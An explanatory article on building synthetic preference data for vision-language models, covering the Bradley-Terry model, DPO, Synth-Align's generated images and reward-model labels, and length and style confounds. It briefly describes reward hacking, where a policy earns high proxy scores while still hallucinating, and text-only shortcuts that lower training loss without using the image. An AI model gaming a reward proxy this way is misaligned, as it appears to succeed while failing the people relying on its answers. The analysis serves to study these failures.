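# Synthetic preference data for vision-language models, labelled by reward models

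## Preference training for models that read images

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. One of the last stages of building such a model is preference training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, label the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make it more likely to write answers like the better ones. At first people did the labelling. In many datasets other models now do it, and in some of them models also generated the images and wrote the answers.

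Most current vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted image together with the question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout for a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, where the connecting network merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into a single image token.

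In the usual order of training, summarized in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers pretrain the vision encoder, fit the connector to an existing language model, tune all the parts on example questions with answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning. Preference training belongs to that last stage and uses very little data by comparison. The Qwen team used about 67 billion tokens to fit the connector alone and about two trillion more to pretrain the whole network, whereas the preference sets discussed below cover roughly 1,000 to 80,000 questions.

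### Hallucination

Hallucination, a statement in an answer that the image does not support, is the fault that developers most often try to remove with preference training. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, though the image shows the motorcycle parked at the roadside with nobody on it. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with more supervised training answered that the rider was a man. Both answers are fluent and fit the question, but the image contradicts them. Even the version with preference training, whose answer the paper presents as an improvement, noted that the motorcycle was parked and then added that the rider could be a man or a woman.

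Models sometimes give answers that don't match the image, partly because of their training examples. LLaVA's developers tuned it on about 150,000 dialogues that GPT-4 had written from captions and object positions, without access to the images, and Sun and colleagues point out that some of these dialogues don't match the pictures. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause, over-reliance on the regularities of language. Questions about a rider's gender usually accompany images that contain a rider, so a model can give a plausible answer while hardly using the image.

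Adding further worked examples is an incomplete remedy, because each one contains a good answer and no information about which bad answers to avoid.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair supplies that information. It consists of an image, a question and two answers, with the preferred answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the motorcycle, the chosen answer might be that nobody is riding it, and the rejected answer that the rider is a woman. It is also often easier to get people to compare two responses than to get experts to write good ones, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

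To make such choices usable in training, most of this work relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

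Here $x$ stands for the image and question together, $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that people would pick each one 50% of the time. If the rewards differ by 2, it predicts that people would pick the higher-scoring answer $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 88\%$ of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, so a reward is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another answer to the same question.

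A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. It gives each answer a score meant to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers commonly make one by replacing a trained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then fitting that number to human choices. The score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for human judgement.

### Direct preference optimisation

With a reward model to hand, developers can train the vision-language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. The standard objective is

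$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy should write answers with high rewards while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was fitted on. It also discourages the policy from settling on one high-scoring answer and repeating it.

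Developers first pursued this objective with reinforcement learning, in which the policy repeatedly generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the scores are used to update the policy. This requires running several large networks at once and is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which avoids this loop by training the policy on preference pairs.

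The derivation is short. The best possible policy under the objective has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy and the reference model, and that training averages over all pairs:

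$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has already had some effect on a pair. The log-ratio of the chosen answer is +2, so the policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The log-ratio of the rejected answer is −1, so the policy is about 0.37 times as likely to write that one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Because $\beta$ is so small, a considerable shift in probabilities lowers the loss only modestly. For a margin of 2, which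 corresponds to 88%, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 20.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the policy still has in the wrong order. The weight is 0.5 at the start, about 0.43 for the pair just worked through, and above 0.5 for a pair with a negative margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make a language model degenerate.

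DPO is still used to train models that read images. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) uses it as the baseline to improve on in reducing hallucinated objects. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), an open model for European Portuguese, has DPO as its third training stage. Its developers found too few public preference sets for vision-language models, so they relied largely on automated labels.

### Why developers replace human labels

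The DPO loss does not depend on who decided that one answer was better. Human labels are the obvious choice, but they are slow to collect. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest effort described here, with 120,000 human-labelled pairs. Its pool of 10 million questions was cut to about 30,000, or 0.3%, before labelling began. More than 50 annotators then worked for two months. The 9,575 questions that called for long answers about an image took over eight minutes each on average, or more than 1,250 hours in total. Labelling can be cheaper when the task is much simpler. Sun and colleagues paid 3,000 US dollars for 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each, in which crowdworkers chose between two responses.

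Disagreement between annotators is another drawback of human labelling. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) call human labelling infeasible at the scale they wanted and cumbersome because the judgements are subjective. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this variation. Even with a reward gap of 2, it predicts that people will choose the lower-reward answer about one time in eight. Averaging out the variation means paying several people to label each pair. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time, but that score can still be wrong.

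Zhang and colleagues object to replacing human annotators with models. In their experiments, GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses, and they argue that the differences between good answers about an image are often too fine for current models to judge. But they concede that human labelling is hard to scale, and they plan to pair annotators with a reward model trained on the data they collected.

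### Three meanings of "synthetic"

A preference set may be called synthetic because a text-to-image model generated the images, because vision-language models wrote the answers, or because a machine supplied the labels, and any one of these can be true without the others. Model-written answers are common even in sets with human labels. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists the origin of each dataset's answers and labels, and LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and M-HalDetect all combine human labels with answers that start from model output. *Multimodal Preference Data Synthetic Alignment with Reward Model* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024), later retitled *Synth-Align*, introduced a set whose distinctive feature is its generated images.

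| Dataset | Size | Images | Answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues | 10,000 pairs | Collected | Model-written | Human |
| VLFeedback, Li and colleagues | 80,000 questions, four answers each | Collected | Model-written | GPT-4V |
| MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues | 120,000 pairs | Mostly collected | Model-written, some by annotators | Human |
| Synth-Align, Wijaya and colleagues | 9,000 pairs | Generated | Model-written | Reward model |

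In MM-RLHF, annotators supplied answers when the responses were tied. They wrote a correct answer if all the responses were equally poor, and added deliberate errors to one response to make a rejected answer if all were equally good.

### From human labels to reward-model labels

Sun and colleagues describe their 2023 model as, to their knowledge, the first successful use of reinforcement learning from human feedback on a vision-language model. They told crowdworkers to choose the more honest response if one hallucinated more than the other, and to consider helpfulness only when both were free of hallucination. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' 10,000 choices then scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. It sometimes missed hallucinations, which made reward hacking possible, where a policy earns a high proxy score while failing the task.

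By December of that year Li and colleagues had replaced human labellers with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time. GPT-4V served as a judge model, a general model prompted to grade answers in words. The researchers drew four answers to each question from a pool of 12 models, and GPT-4V rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, for faithfulness to the image and for ethical problems. They then ranked the answers by the average of the three ratings, which gave six preference pairs per question, minus any ties.

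As a check, three people compared answers on 100 sampled pairs and agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time on average. That is encouraging, but with 100 pairs the figure could easily be off by seven points in either direction. GPT-4V also graded its own answers, giving them an average of 4.70 against 3.98 for the next best model. It was probably the strongest model in the pool, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own style. They also found that their labels improved models more consistently than a human-labelled set did, and suggest this is because their data had broader coverage. If so, the gain came from the range of questions and is weak evidence about who should label the answers.

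Other groups then tried open models as judges, partly to save money. In December 2024, Wijaya and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was too expensive to use at scale, and that both GPT-4 and the open models were prone to hallucination, so their labels could make the problem worse. They instead used existing reward models, one to choose images and one to choose answers, and used GPT-4 only to write the image prompts and the questions. Human judgement still affects the data indirectly, because the model that selected the images was trained on human feedback.

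Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate: models produce an image, a question about it and several candidate answers.
2. Score: a reward model gives each answer a number.
3. Pair: the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The size of the gap drops out at this point. On the Bradley-Terry scale a gap of 0.2 predicts a preference of only 55%, yet in plain DPO such a pair carries the same label as one with a gap of 2.
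4. Train: DPO makes the policy more likely to write the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, than the reference model was.

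## Generating the images, questions and candidate answers

Wijaya and colleagues describe how they built Synth-Align in enough detail to follow an example from the first prompt to the finished pair.

### From an image prompt to a preference pair

GPT-4 first writes short scene descriptions as image prompts, covering ten topics: art, food, daily activities, holidays, industry, nature, school, transport, cities and weather. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, then generates four images from each prompt.

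The four attempts differ in guidance scale, a setting for how strongly the generator follows the prompt. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and turns it into an image over many small steps. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_p$, and one without it, $v_\varnothing$, and combines them using the guidance scale $g$:

$$v = v_\varnothing + g\,(v_p - v_\varnothing)$$

At $g = 1$ the generator uses the prediction made with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect, which usually brings the image closer to the description but can also make it look harsh or distorted. Wijaya and colleagues use scales of 5, 7, 9 and 11.

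A reward model called ImageReward scores the four images, and the pipeline keeps the highest-scoring one. For a prompt about an elderly couple feeding ducks, the image at scale 7 scored 2.23 and shows the couple sitting close to the ducks. The image at scale 9 scored −0.18 and seems to show them standing in the water. ImageReward's developers fitted it with the Bradley-Terry formula, so a gap of 2.41 means people would be expected to choose the first image over the second about 92% of the time. For a prompt about a metro train crossing a bridge, two of the images scored 2.08 and 2.15, a gap of 0.07, which corresponds to an expected preference of only 52%.

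GPT-4o next writes a question, taking the details from the original image prompt. The metro question asks what views passengers enjoy as the train crosses a river, "with city skyscrapers visible in the distance". Open vision-language models answer each question. Wijaya and colleagues at first used four LLaVA-1.6 models built around different language models. In their later version, they list three LLaVA-1.6 models and two InternVL models, but still report four answers per question. A second reward model scores the answers, and the best and worst form the pair.

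For the metro question, the chosen answer is about 90 words and the rejected one about 125. Both mention the skyline and the river. The chosen answer praises the beauty of the scene, while the rejected one adds things that might be there, such as parkland, boats and other bridges. Wijaya and colleagues count this speculation against it, which is reasonable because someone asking about a picture has no use for guesses. But the rejected answer mostly hedges its guesses with words like "possibly" and "may". Training on this pair teaches a policy to give shorter, more confident answers at least as much as it teaches accuracy.

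At one pair per prompt, 9,000 pairs require 36,000 images and 36,000 answers, and the pipeline discards 27,000 of the images and half of the answers by design. Open models do all of that work, so the waste is affordable. But OpenAI's proprietary models write the prompts and questions, so their tendencies shape the data's subject matter even though they never grade an answer.

### How good is the image filter?

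In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed to predict which of several generated images people would like best. They took 8,878 prompts that users had given to an image generator, with four to nine images for each. Trained annotators rated every image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt. The rankings gave about 137,000 comparisons.

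The usual alternative to ImageReward is CLIP, a model trained to measure how well an image matches a piece of text. On 6,399 held-out comparisons, ImageReward agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time and CLIP 54.8%, where guessing would give 50%. ImageReward's rate is close to the 65.3% agreement between two annotators. Among eight images, ImageReward ranked the human favourite first in 39.6% of cases and CLIP in 27.2%. A random pick would be right 12.5% of the time if each set has a single favourite.

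An independent check gives a less flattering result. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, compared several scorers on three sets of human preferences:

| Scorer | ImageReward's own test set | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| Aesthetic classifier | 57.4% | 76.8% | 56.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
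| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% |

ImageReward beat CLIP on all three sets, but by only 0.3 percentage points on Pick-a-Pic, whose labels came from web users. HPS v2, another reward model trained on human choices, beat ImageReward on all three.

The aesthetic classifier scores how attractive an image is without using the prompt, yet it predicted human choices on HPD v2 better than ImageReward did. So people's preferences between images depend heavily on looks. That is a problem for a filter at this stage, because the questions are written from the prompt, and a plain image containing everything the prompt describes is more useful than an attractive one that is missing a detail.

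In one of two checks, Wijaya and colleagues counted how often ImageReward and CLIP selected the same images, and concluded that the overlap was significant. The two picked the same top image for 36.8% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected by chance when there are four images to choose from. Their top-two and top-three selections overlapped by 59.5% and 79.1%. If those figures are the average share of images in common, which is the reading that fits them best, chance would give 50% and 75%. The overlap is therefore only slightly above chance. It also can't show which scorer is right when they differ, though some disagreement is harmless because two images as similar as those of the metro train are nearly interchangeable.

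The other check tests quality more directly. GPT-4o was given a caption and two images, one picked by ImageReward and one by CLIP, and chose the better match. It chose ImageReward's image 53 times and CLIP's 37 times, with 10 ties. In a sign test, which leaves out the ties, a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, so the result doesn't reach the customary 5% threshold. ImageReward may well be the better filter, as the human comparisons suggest, but 100 comparisons by a judge model are too few to establish that for these images. They are also the only evidence here on Stable Diffusion 3, because Xu and colleagues used older generators.

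The filter only ranks images, however accurate it is. It removes many of those with distorted hands and misaligned bodies, which Wijaya and colleagues show among their discarded images, but if all four attempts at a prompt are bad, the least bad one still enters the dataset. A minimum score would prevent that. Another precaution is to use more than one scorer. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) labels generated images with several reward models and combines the scores, so that the faults of one model have less influence on the ranking.

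### Generated images and photographs

The main argument for generating images is that developers can control what they show, including rare scenes. Wijaya and colleagues stress the value of this where real images are scarce or hard to obtain. They make little use of it in their own data, whose subjects include food, schools and city streets, because real photographs of these are plentiful.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, put the control to better use by building pairs meant to teach a policy to notice when a question assumes something false. They generated 27,400 images and checked the contents with Grounding-DINO, a detector that searches an image for a named object. They could then write questions about both the objects an image contained and those it lacked. When a question assumes an absent object, the chosen answer should point out that the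 object isn't there, and the rejected answer should answer as if it were.

Synth-Align has no such check, so its questions can have this fault. GPT-4o takes the details of a question from the prompt, so if Stable Diffusion had drawn the metro bridge without a skyline, the question would still have mentioned skyscrapers. Khayatan and colleagues measured how vision-language models respond to questions that assume an absent object, using photographs from COCO, a large dataset of labelled everyday scenes. For a photograph of a baseball game with no baseball cap in it, the direct question was whether the image contains a cap, and the loaded question was what logo appears on the batter's cap. LLaVA-1.5 answered 54.6% of direct questions about plausible but absent objects correctly, but rejected the false assumption in only 6.3% of loaded questions. Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, scored 81.5% and 64.8%.

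Synth-Align's answers come from other models, so these rates don't carry over exactly. But if a missing detail leads every model to produce the same hallucination, the pipeline marks the best-written version of it as preferred. Wijaya and colleagues don't report how often the selected images lack something that the question mentions. Checking a few hundred of them by hand would answer this with little effort.

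They do acknowledge other risks, namely that generated data can narrow the variety of what a model sees, and that any bias in the image generator passes into the dataset and may grow there. Wijaya and colleagues offer some reassurance about variety, since their prompts and answers resemble one another less than those in LLaVA-RLHF and RLAIF-V do. But that comparison covers only text, and a single generator could still draw varied prompts in much the same style.

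Khayatan and colleagues provide good evidence that at least some effects of training on generated images, good and bad, carry over to photographs. After training on 20,000 of their pairs, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 83.5% of false assumptions about COCO photographs, up from 5.9%, and Qwen2-VL rejected 80.4%, up from 58.0%. Part of the gain came from a greater tendency to reject assumptions in general. On a separate test called CP-Bench, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions whose assumptions were true fell from 100% to 75.5%.

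Neither group directly tested whether photographs would have worked better than generated images. A direct test would train the same policy on two sets of pairs that differ only in whether the images are generated. A brief search of the literature found no other study of preference training that ran one. Comparisons between Synth-Align and sets built on photographs don't answer the question, because those sets also differ in their questions, answers, labels and size. Khayatan and colleagues leave mixtures of real and generated images to future work.

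### Answers from several models

Ideally, the two answers in a pair would differ only in how well they answer the question. In practice they also differ in length, tone, format and vocabulary, and the labels used in DPO do not indicate which difference made one answer preferred. The size of these differences depends on where the answers come from.

VLFeedback and Synth-Align both collect answers from different models. The models in VLFeedback's pool differ widely in ability. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports an average rating of 2.35 for the weakest, MMICL, and 4.70 for GPT-4V. A pool like this ensures that some answers will be clearly better than others, but it also ties an answer's quality to the model that wrote it, and so to that model's style.

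The chosen answers can come mostly from one model. Suppose a strong model and a weak model answer the same 100 questions. The strong model gets 80 right and the weak one 50, and their mistakes are independent. Then only the strong model is right on 40 questions, only the weak model is right on 10, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 50. A perfect scorer that drops ties keeps 50 pairs, and the strong model wrote the chosen answer in 40 of them.

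If the strong model writes full paragraphs and the weak model writes single sentences, the rule "prefer the paragraph" predicts the label for 80% of the pairs without using the image. This is a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording that predicts the preference label, and it arises even though the scorer made no mistakes. If the scorer broke ties in favour of the better-written answer, the shortcut would be stronger, because the paragraph would win 90 pairs out of 100.

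A policy that learns the shortcut lowers its DPO loss. The best it can do with a rule that is right 80% of the time is to favour paragraphs by a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. That brings the average loss down from 0.69 to

$$-0.8 \log 0.8 - 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx 0.50$$

The loss falls by more than a quarter without the policy learning anything about looking at pictures. The developers could remove the shortcut by keeping only 10 of the 40 pairs that the strong model won, so that each style wins equally often, but this would leave them with 20 of the 50 pairs.

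In one experiment, Li and colleagues let authorship alone decide the label. They ignored the ratings and always marked GPT-4V's answer as chosen and another model's answer as rejected. On the perception half of MME, a benchmark of questions with a prescribed answer format, the trained policy scored 1,210, down from 1,439 before training. It had learned to answer in detail, as GPT-4V does, and no longer kept to the format. A second rule, always choosing the longest answer, gave 1,334. Training on pairs labelled by GPT-4V's ratings raised the score to 1,540, so the ratings contained useful information beyond who wrote an answer or how long it was. The experiment shows that authorship doesn't dominate the rated labels, but it doesn't rule out some influence.

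Synth-Align's pool of models is more uniform, particularly in its first version, where all four belonged to one family, but some of the confound remains. Wijaya and colleagues say the preferred answers in their examples succeed because of descriptive language, smooth flow and narrative coherence, while the rejected answers, "though factual", are often narrower. In pairs like those, both answers are true and the label favours the richer style. The paper doesn't report how often each model supplied the chosen answer, which would show how much authorship matters across the whole dataset.

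### Repeated samples from one model

Asking one model the same question several times is a simple way to remove differences in authorship, and RLAIF-V builds its candidates this way. The answers share a vocabulary, format and level of skill, but they vary because the model chooses each token with some randomness. If two samples from the strong model in the example above are each right 80% of the time, exactly one of them is right on 32 questions out of 100, and it can't be identified by a model's characteristic style.

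Length is harder to remove because longer answers are more likely to contain an error. Suppose each separate claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being true. An answer with 5 claims then has a 77% chance of being free of errors, and one with 15 claims has a 46% chance. If the scorer rejects any answer with an error, the rejected answers will tend to be longer, and the policy can score better by describing less of the picture. A scorer that rewards rich description favours longer answers instead.

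For this reason, some developers match the two answers in length. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) balances lengths across its pairs so that length doesn't become an unintended signal. CLIP-DPO, a method described in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), uses CLIP to rank answers by how well they match the image, then keeps pairs of similar length whose ranks are far apart. Confidence, flattery and hedging are harder to balance because they are harder to measure than length.

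### Injected errors

Another approach is to add errors to a good answer. According to Li and colleagues, POVID inserts hallucinated content into an answer and uses the altered version as the rejected one. This method needs no scorer, because it is already known which answer contains the error. The two answers can also be almost identical apart from the error, so they differ little in length or tone.

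The remaining difference is that one text is original and the other has been edited. A model that edits a paragraph it didn't write can leave traces, such as a sentence that doesn't follow from the one before or a detail that nobody would expect in the scene. A policy can learn to avoid these traces without using the image. The inserted errors may also be ones the policy would never make, in which case learning to avoid them is of little use.

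Results for POVID are inconsistent. Li and colleagues tested its released model on MMHal-Bench, where a GPT-4 model grades answers for hallucination and higher scores are better. It scored 2.69, up from 2.42 for LLaVA-1.5, but its MME perception score fell from 1,511 to 1,424. Wijaya and colleagues list a lower MMHal-Bench score for POVID (2.08) than for LLaVA-1.5 (2.36). Differences in the grading model or the test set-up could explain the conflict, but either way the evidence for this dataset is limited.

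To make the errors more natural, BPO, a set of 180,000 pairs used in *DA-DPO* (2026), combines errors inserted by a language model with answers that a model gives when its view of the image is weakened. With less visual information, the model relies more on what usually appears in such scenes and makes the kind of mistake it would make unprompted. However, weakening the image may also make the answers vaguer, which gives the policy another difference to learn.

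Khayatan and colleagues instead have the policy write most of its own bad answer. They pick one sentence from a description the policy wrote, with later sentences more likely to be picked. They replace it with the start of a sentence saying that an absent object is present, and have the policy continue from there. The result keeps the original's fluency and structure, and the error is surrounded by the policy's own prose.

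They also had a language model write rejected answers that keep the right object but give it the wrong attribute. To compare types of pairs, the researchers removed one type at a time while holding the total at 20,000. Removing the attribute pairs lowered results on every benchmark, whereas removing other types mainly hurt tests with similar questions. The attribute pairs use the same questions as another group in the dataset and differ only in how the answers were made, so how the rejected answer is made matters even when the questions are the same.

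### The policy's own answers

Preference pairs are on-policy when the policy being trained generated both answers. Besides having a uniform style, these pairs train the policy on answers it could plausibly produce. DPO changes the probabilities of the specific answers it trains on, and lowering the probability of an answer the policy would never generate does little to improve the answers it does generate.

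The difficulty is getting a good and a bad answer from the same model and knowing which is which. *HII-DPO* (2026) prompts the policy with images built to provoke hallucinations and picks out the object names in its answers. If Grounding-DINO can't find a named object in the image, the answer is labelled as rejected. The labels therefore also reflect the detector's errors. It may miss small or partly hidden objects, and a policy trained on these labels would learn to leave such objects out. This check also doesn't catch mistakes about number, colour or action.

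Khayatan and colleagues produce contrasting answers by adding a hint to the question, which is a correct or incorrect statement about which objects are present. They keep the policy's new answer if it differs enough in meaning from its original one. At first they gave a hint for only one of the two answers. For questions that asked for a description, this changed the answer's length as well as its accuracy, and the trained policy drifted towards very short or very long descriptions. Giving hints for both answers, one true and one false, corrected the length problem. Even when the same model writes both answers, the way it is prompted can therefore introduce a difference, such as length, that predicts the label.

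A policy can learn from preference pairs made with another model. Khayatan and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL on pairs made with LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-1.5 on pairs made with Qwen2-VL, and found that the data largely transferred, with some differences between the models. Synth-Align depends on the same kind of transfer, because LLaVA-1.5, the first policy trained on it, wrote none of the answers.

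### Choosing which answers to pair

Once the answers have scores, the dataset's builders must choose which ones to pair. For example, four answers to one question might score 2.0, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.5, while four answers to another might score 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1.

Synth-Align pairs the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one. The score gaps for the two questions here are 2.5 and 0.2. This rule discards the two middle answers, so it uses only one of the six possible comparisons. It keeps every question, including those like the second, where the label is close to random.

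A minimum gap of 1 does the reverse, admitting four of the six possible pairs from the first question and none from the second. The labels become more reliable, at least as measured by the scorer, but the dropped questions are not a random sample. Some have four equally good answers, so the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. In others, one answer gets a single colour or number wrong and its score barely drops. A developer trying to reduce hallucination would most like to keep these questions.

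VLFeedback sits between the two, because Li and colleagues drop only the ties. Their 82,400 questions, with four answers each, allow about 494,000 pairs. Dropping ties removes roughly a fifth of these and leaves 399,400. For a smaller comparison with a human-labelled set, they instead used only the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each of 1,400 questions.

When the answers come from several models, choosing pairs with wide gaps also tends to increase the contrast in style, because the best and worst of four answers are more likely than a middle pair to come from the strongest and weakest models. CLIP-DPO also requires the two answers to be similar in length, which partly corrects this problem.

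There is some evidence that discarding pairs does little harm. *When Data is the Algorithm* compared five preference datasets for text-only models and found that their score margins differed considerably. It then drew a mixture from all five, leaving out noisy and redundant pairs. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results.

A developer can also keep the doubtful pairs and give them less weight. Khayatan and colleagues had a language model rate the contrast in each pair from 1, for two versions of the same answer, to 3, for a clear conflict over whether an object is present. They then multiplied each pair's DPO loss by its rating. For LLaVA-1.5, this raised accuracy on direct questions about absent objects from 76.5% to 81.3%, but lowered it on questions about present objects from 87.4% to 84.3%. The weights also raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s, the share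 of descriptions that mention an object not in the image, from 12.0% to 14.8%, but lowered Qwen2-VL's from 23.4% to 19.4%. These changes are small compared with the effect of training on the unweighted pairs, which had cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 53% to 12.0%.

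## How reward models score the answers

A scorer ranks several answers to the same question, using only what it receives as input. Synth-Align's answer scorer takes only text, which is surprising for questions about pictures, so its labels can't directly reflect whether an answer matches the image.

### ArmoRM, a text-only reward model

Wijaya and colleagues score answers with Llama-3-8B-ArmoRM. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced this model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* and built it from Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with no vision encoder. ArmoRM takes the prompt and response joined as text, and it cannot take an image.

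A typical reward model returns one number and no reason for it. To make the scores easier to interpret, Wang and colleagues had ArmoRM predict 19 separate ratings first, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and safety. The language model converts the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into a list of numbers, $f(x \oplus y)$, and a linear layer $w$ converts that list into ratings. Fitting the layer means finding the $w$ with the smallest squared error against the ratings $r$ in the training data:

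$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| w^{\top} f(x \oplus y) - r \big\|^2$$

A small second network, the gate, takes only the prompt and sets a weight $g_i$ for each rating. The weights are never negative and sum to one. A prompt that could easily lead to a dangerous answer can put most of the weight on safety, while a maths problem can put it on helpfulness. The final score is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

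Without the subtraction, the weighted average would favour long answers, because most of the ratings tend to rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated text responses.

In an invented example, the score combines two ratings, helpfulness (weight 0.6) and correctness (weight 0.4), with a $\lambda$ of 0.2 for both. A wordy answer gets 0.70 for helpfulness, 0.65 for correctness and 0.80 for verbosity, while a shorter one gets 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60. The wordy answer scores higher before the verbosity penalty (0.68 to 0.66), but the shorter answer scores higher after it (0.54 to 0.52), despite its lower rating for correctness.

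ArmoRM's scores lie close together because its developers rescaled every rating to a range of 0 to 1. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of the inner workings of reward models, found average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 between the answers in its test pairs, compared with 4 to 10 for another reward model of similar size. ArmoRM's gaps have to be scaled up before they go into the Bradley-Terry formula, so when Wang and colleagues trained the gate, they multiplied $R$ by a factor that started at 100 and that training could adjust. At 100, a gap of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to an expected preference of 88% for the higher-scoring answer. A rule that keeps only pairs with a raw gap of at least 1 would discard nearly every pair ArmoRM scored, so developers have to set such thresholds separately for each reward model.

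ArmoRM took little compute to build. Wang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that four of the five had already helped train as a reward model, and left it unchanged. They fitted the linear layer on a CPU and the gate on a single GPU.

In Synth-Align, ArmoRM most likely received both the question and the answer, although Wijaya and colleagues write its score as a function of the answer alone, both in the later paper and in the algorithm of their first version. This notation is probably shorthand, because they also write ImageReward's score as a function of the image alone, and ImageReward needs the prompt too. ArmoRM's gate also can't set sensible weights without a question.

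Wijaya and colleagues also say that the score reflects helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These are the five of ArmoRM's 19 ratings that come from the HelpSteer dataset. If they used ArmoRM's standard output, the score included all 19 ratings and a penalty for verbosity. If they added up the five HelpSteer ratings instead, verbosity counted in an answer's favour. The chosen answer is the shorter one in both pairs they print, which fits the standard output better, but two pairs are too few to show which method they used.

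### What a text-only scorer can detect

In one of those pairs, the question asks how a ceramic vase's flowing lines and blue-green glaze mimic the motion of ocean waves. Both answers repeat these details, and neither adds anything about the vase that could only have come from the picture. Wijaya and colleagues fault the rejected answer for repetition, though the chosen one also mentions the ocean's colours twice. If Stable Diffusion had drawn a vase with straight red stripes, both answers would have been wrong, but ArmoRM's scores would not have changed.

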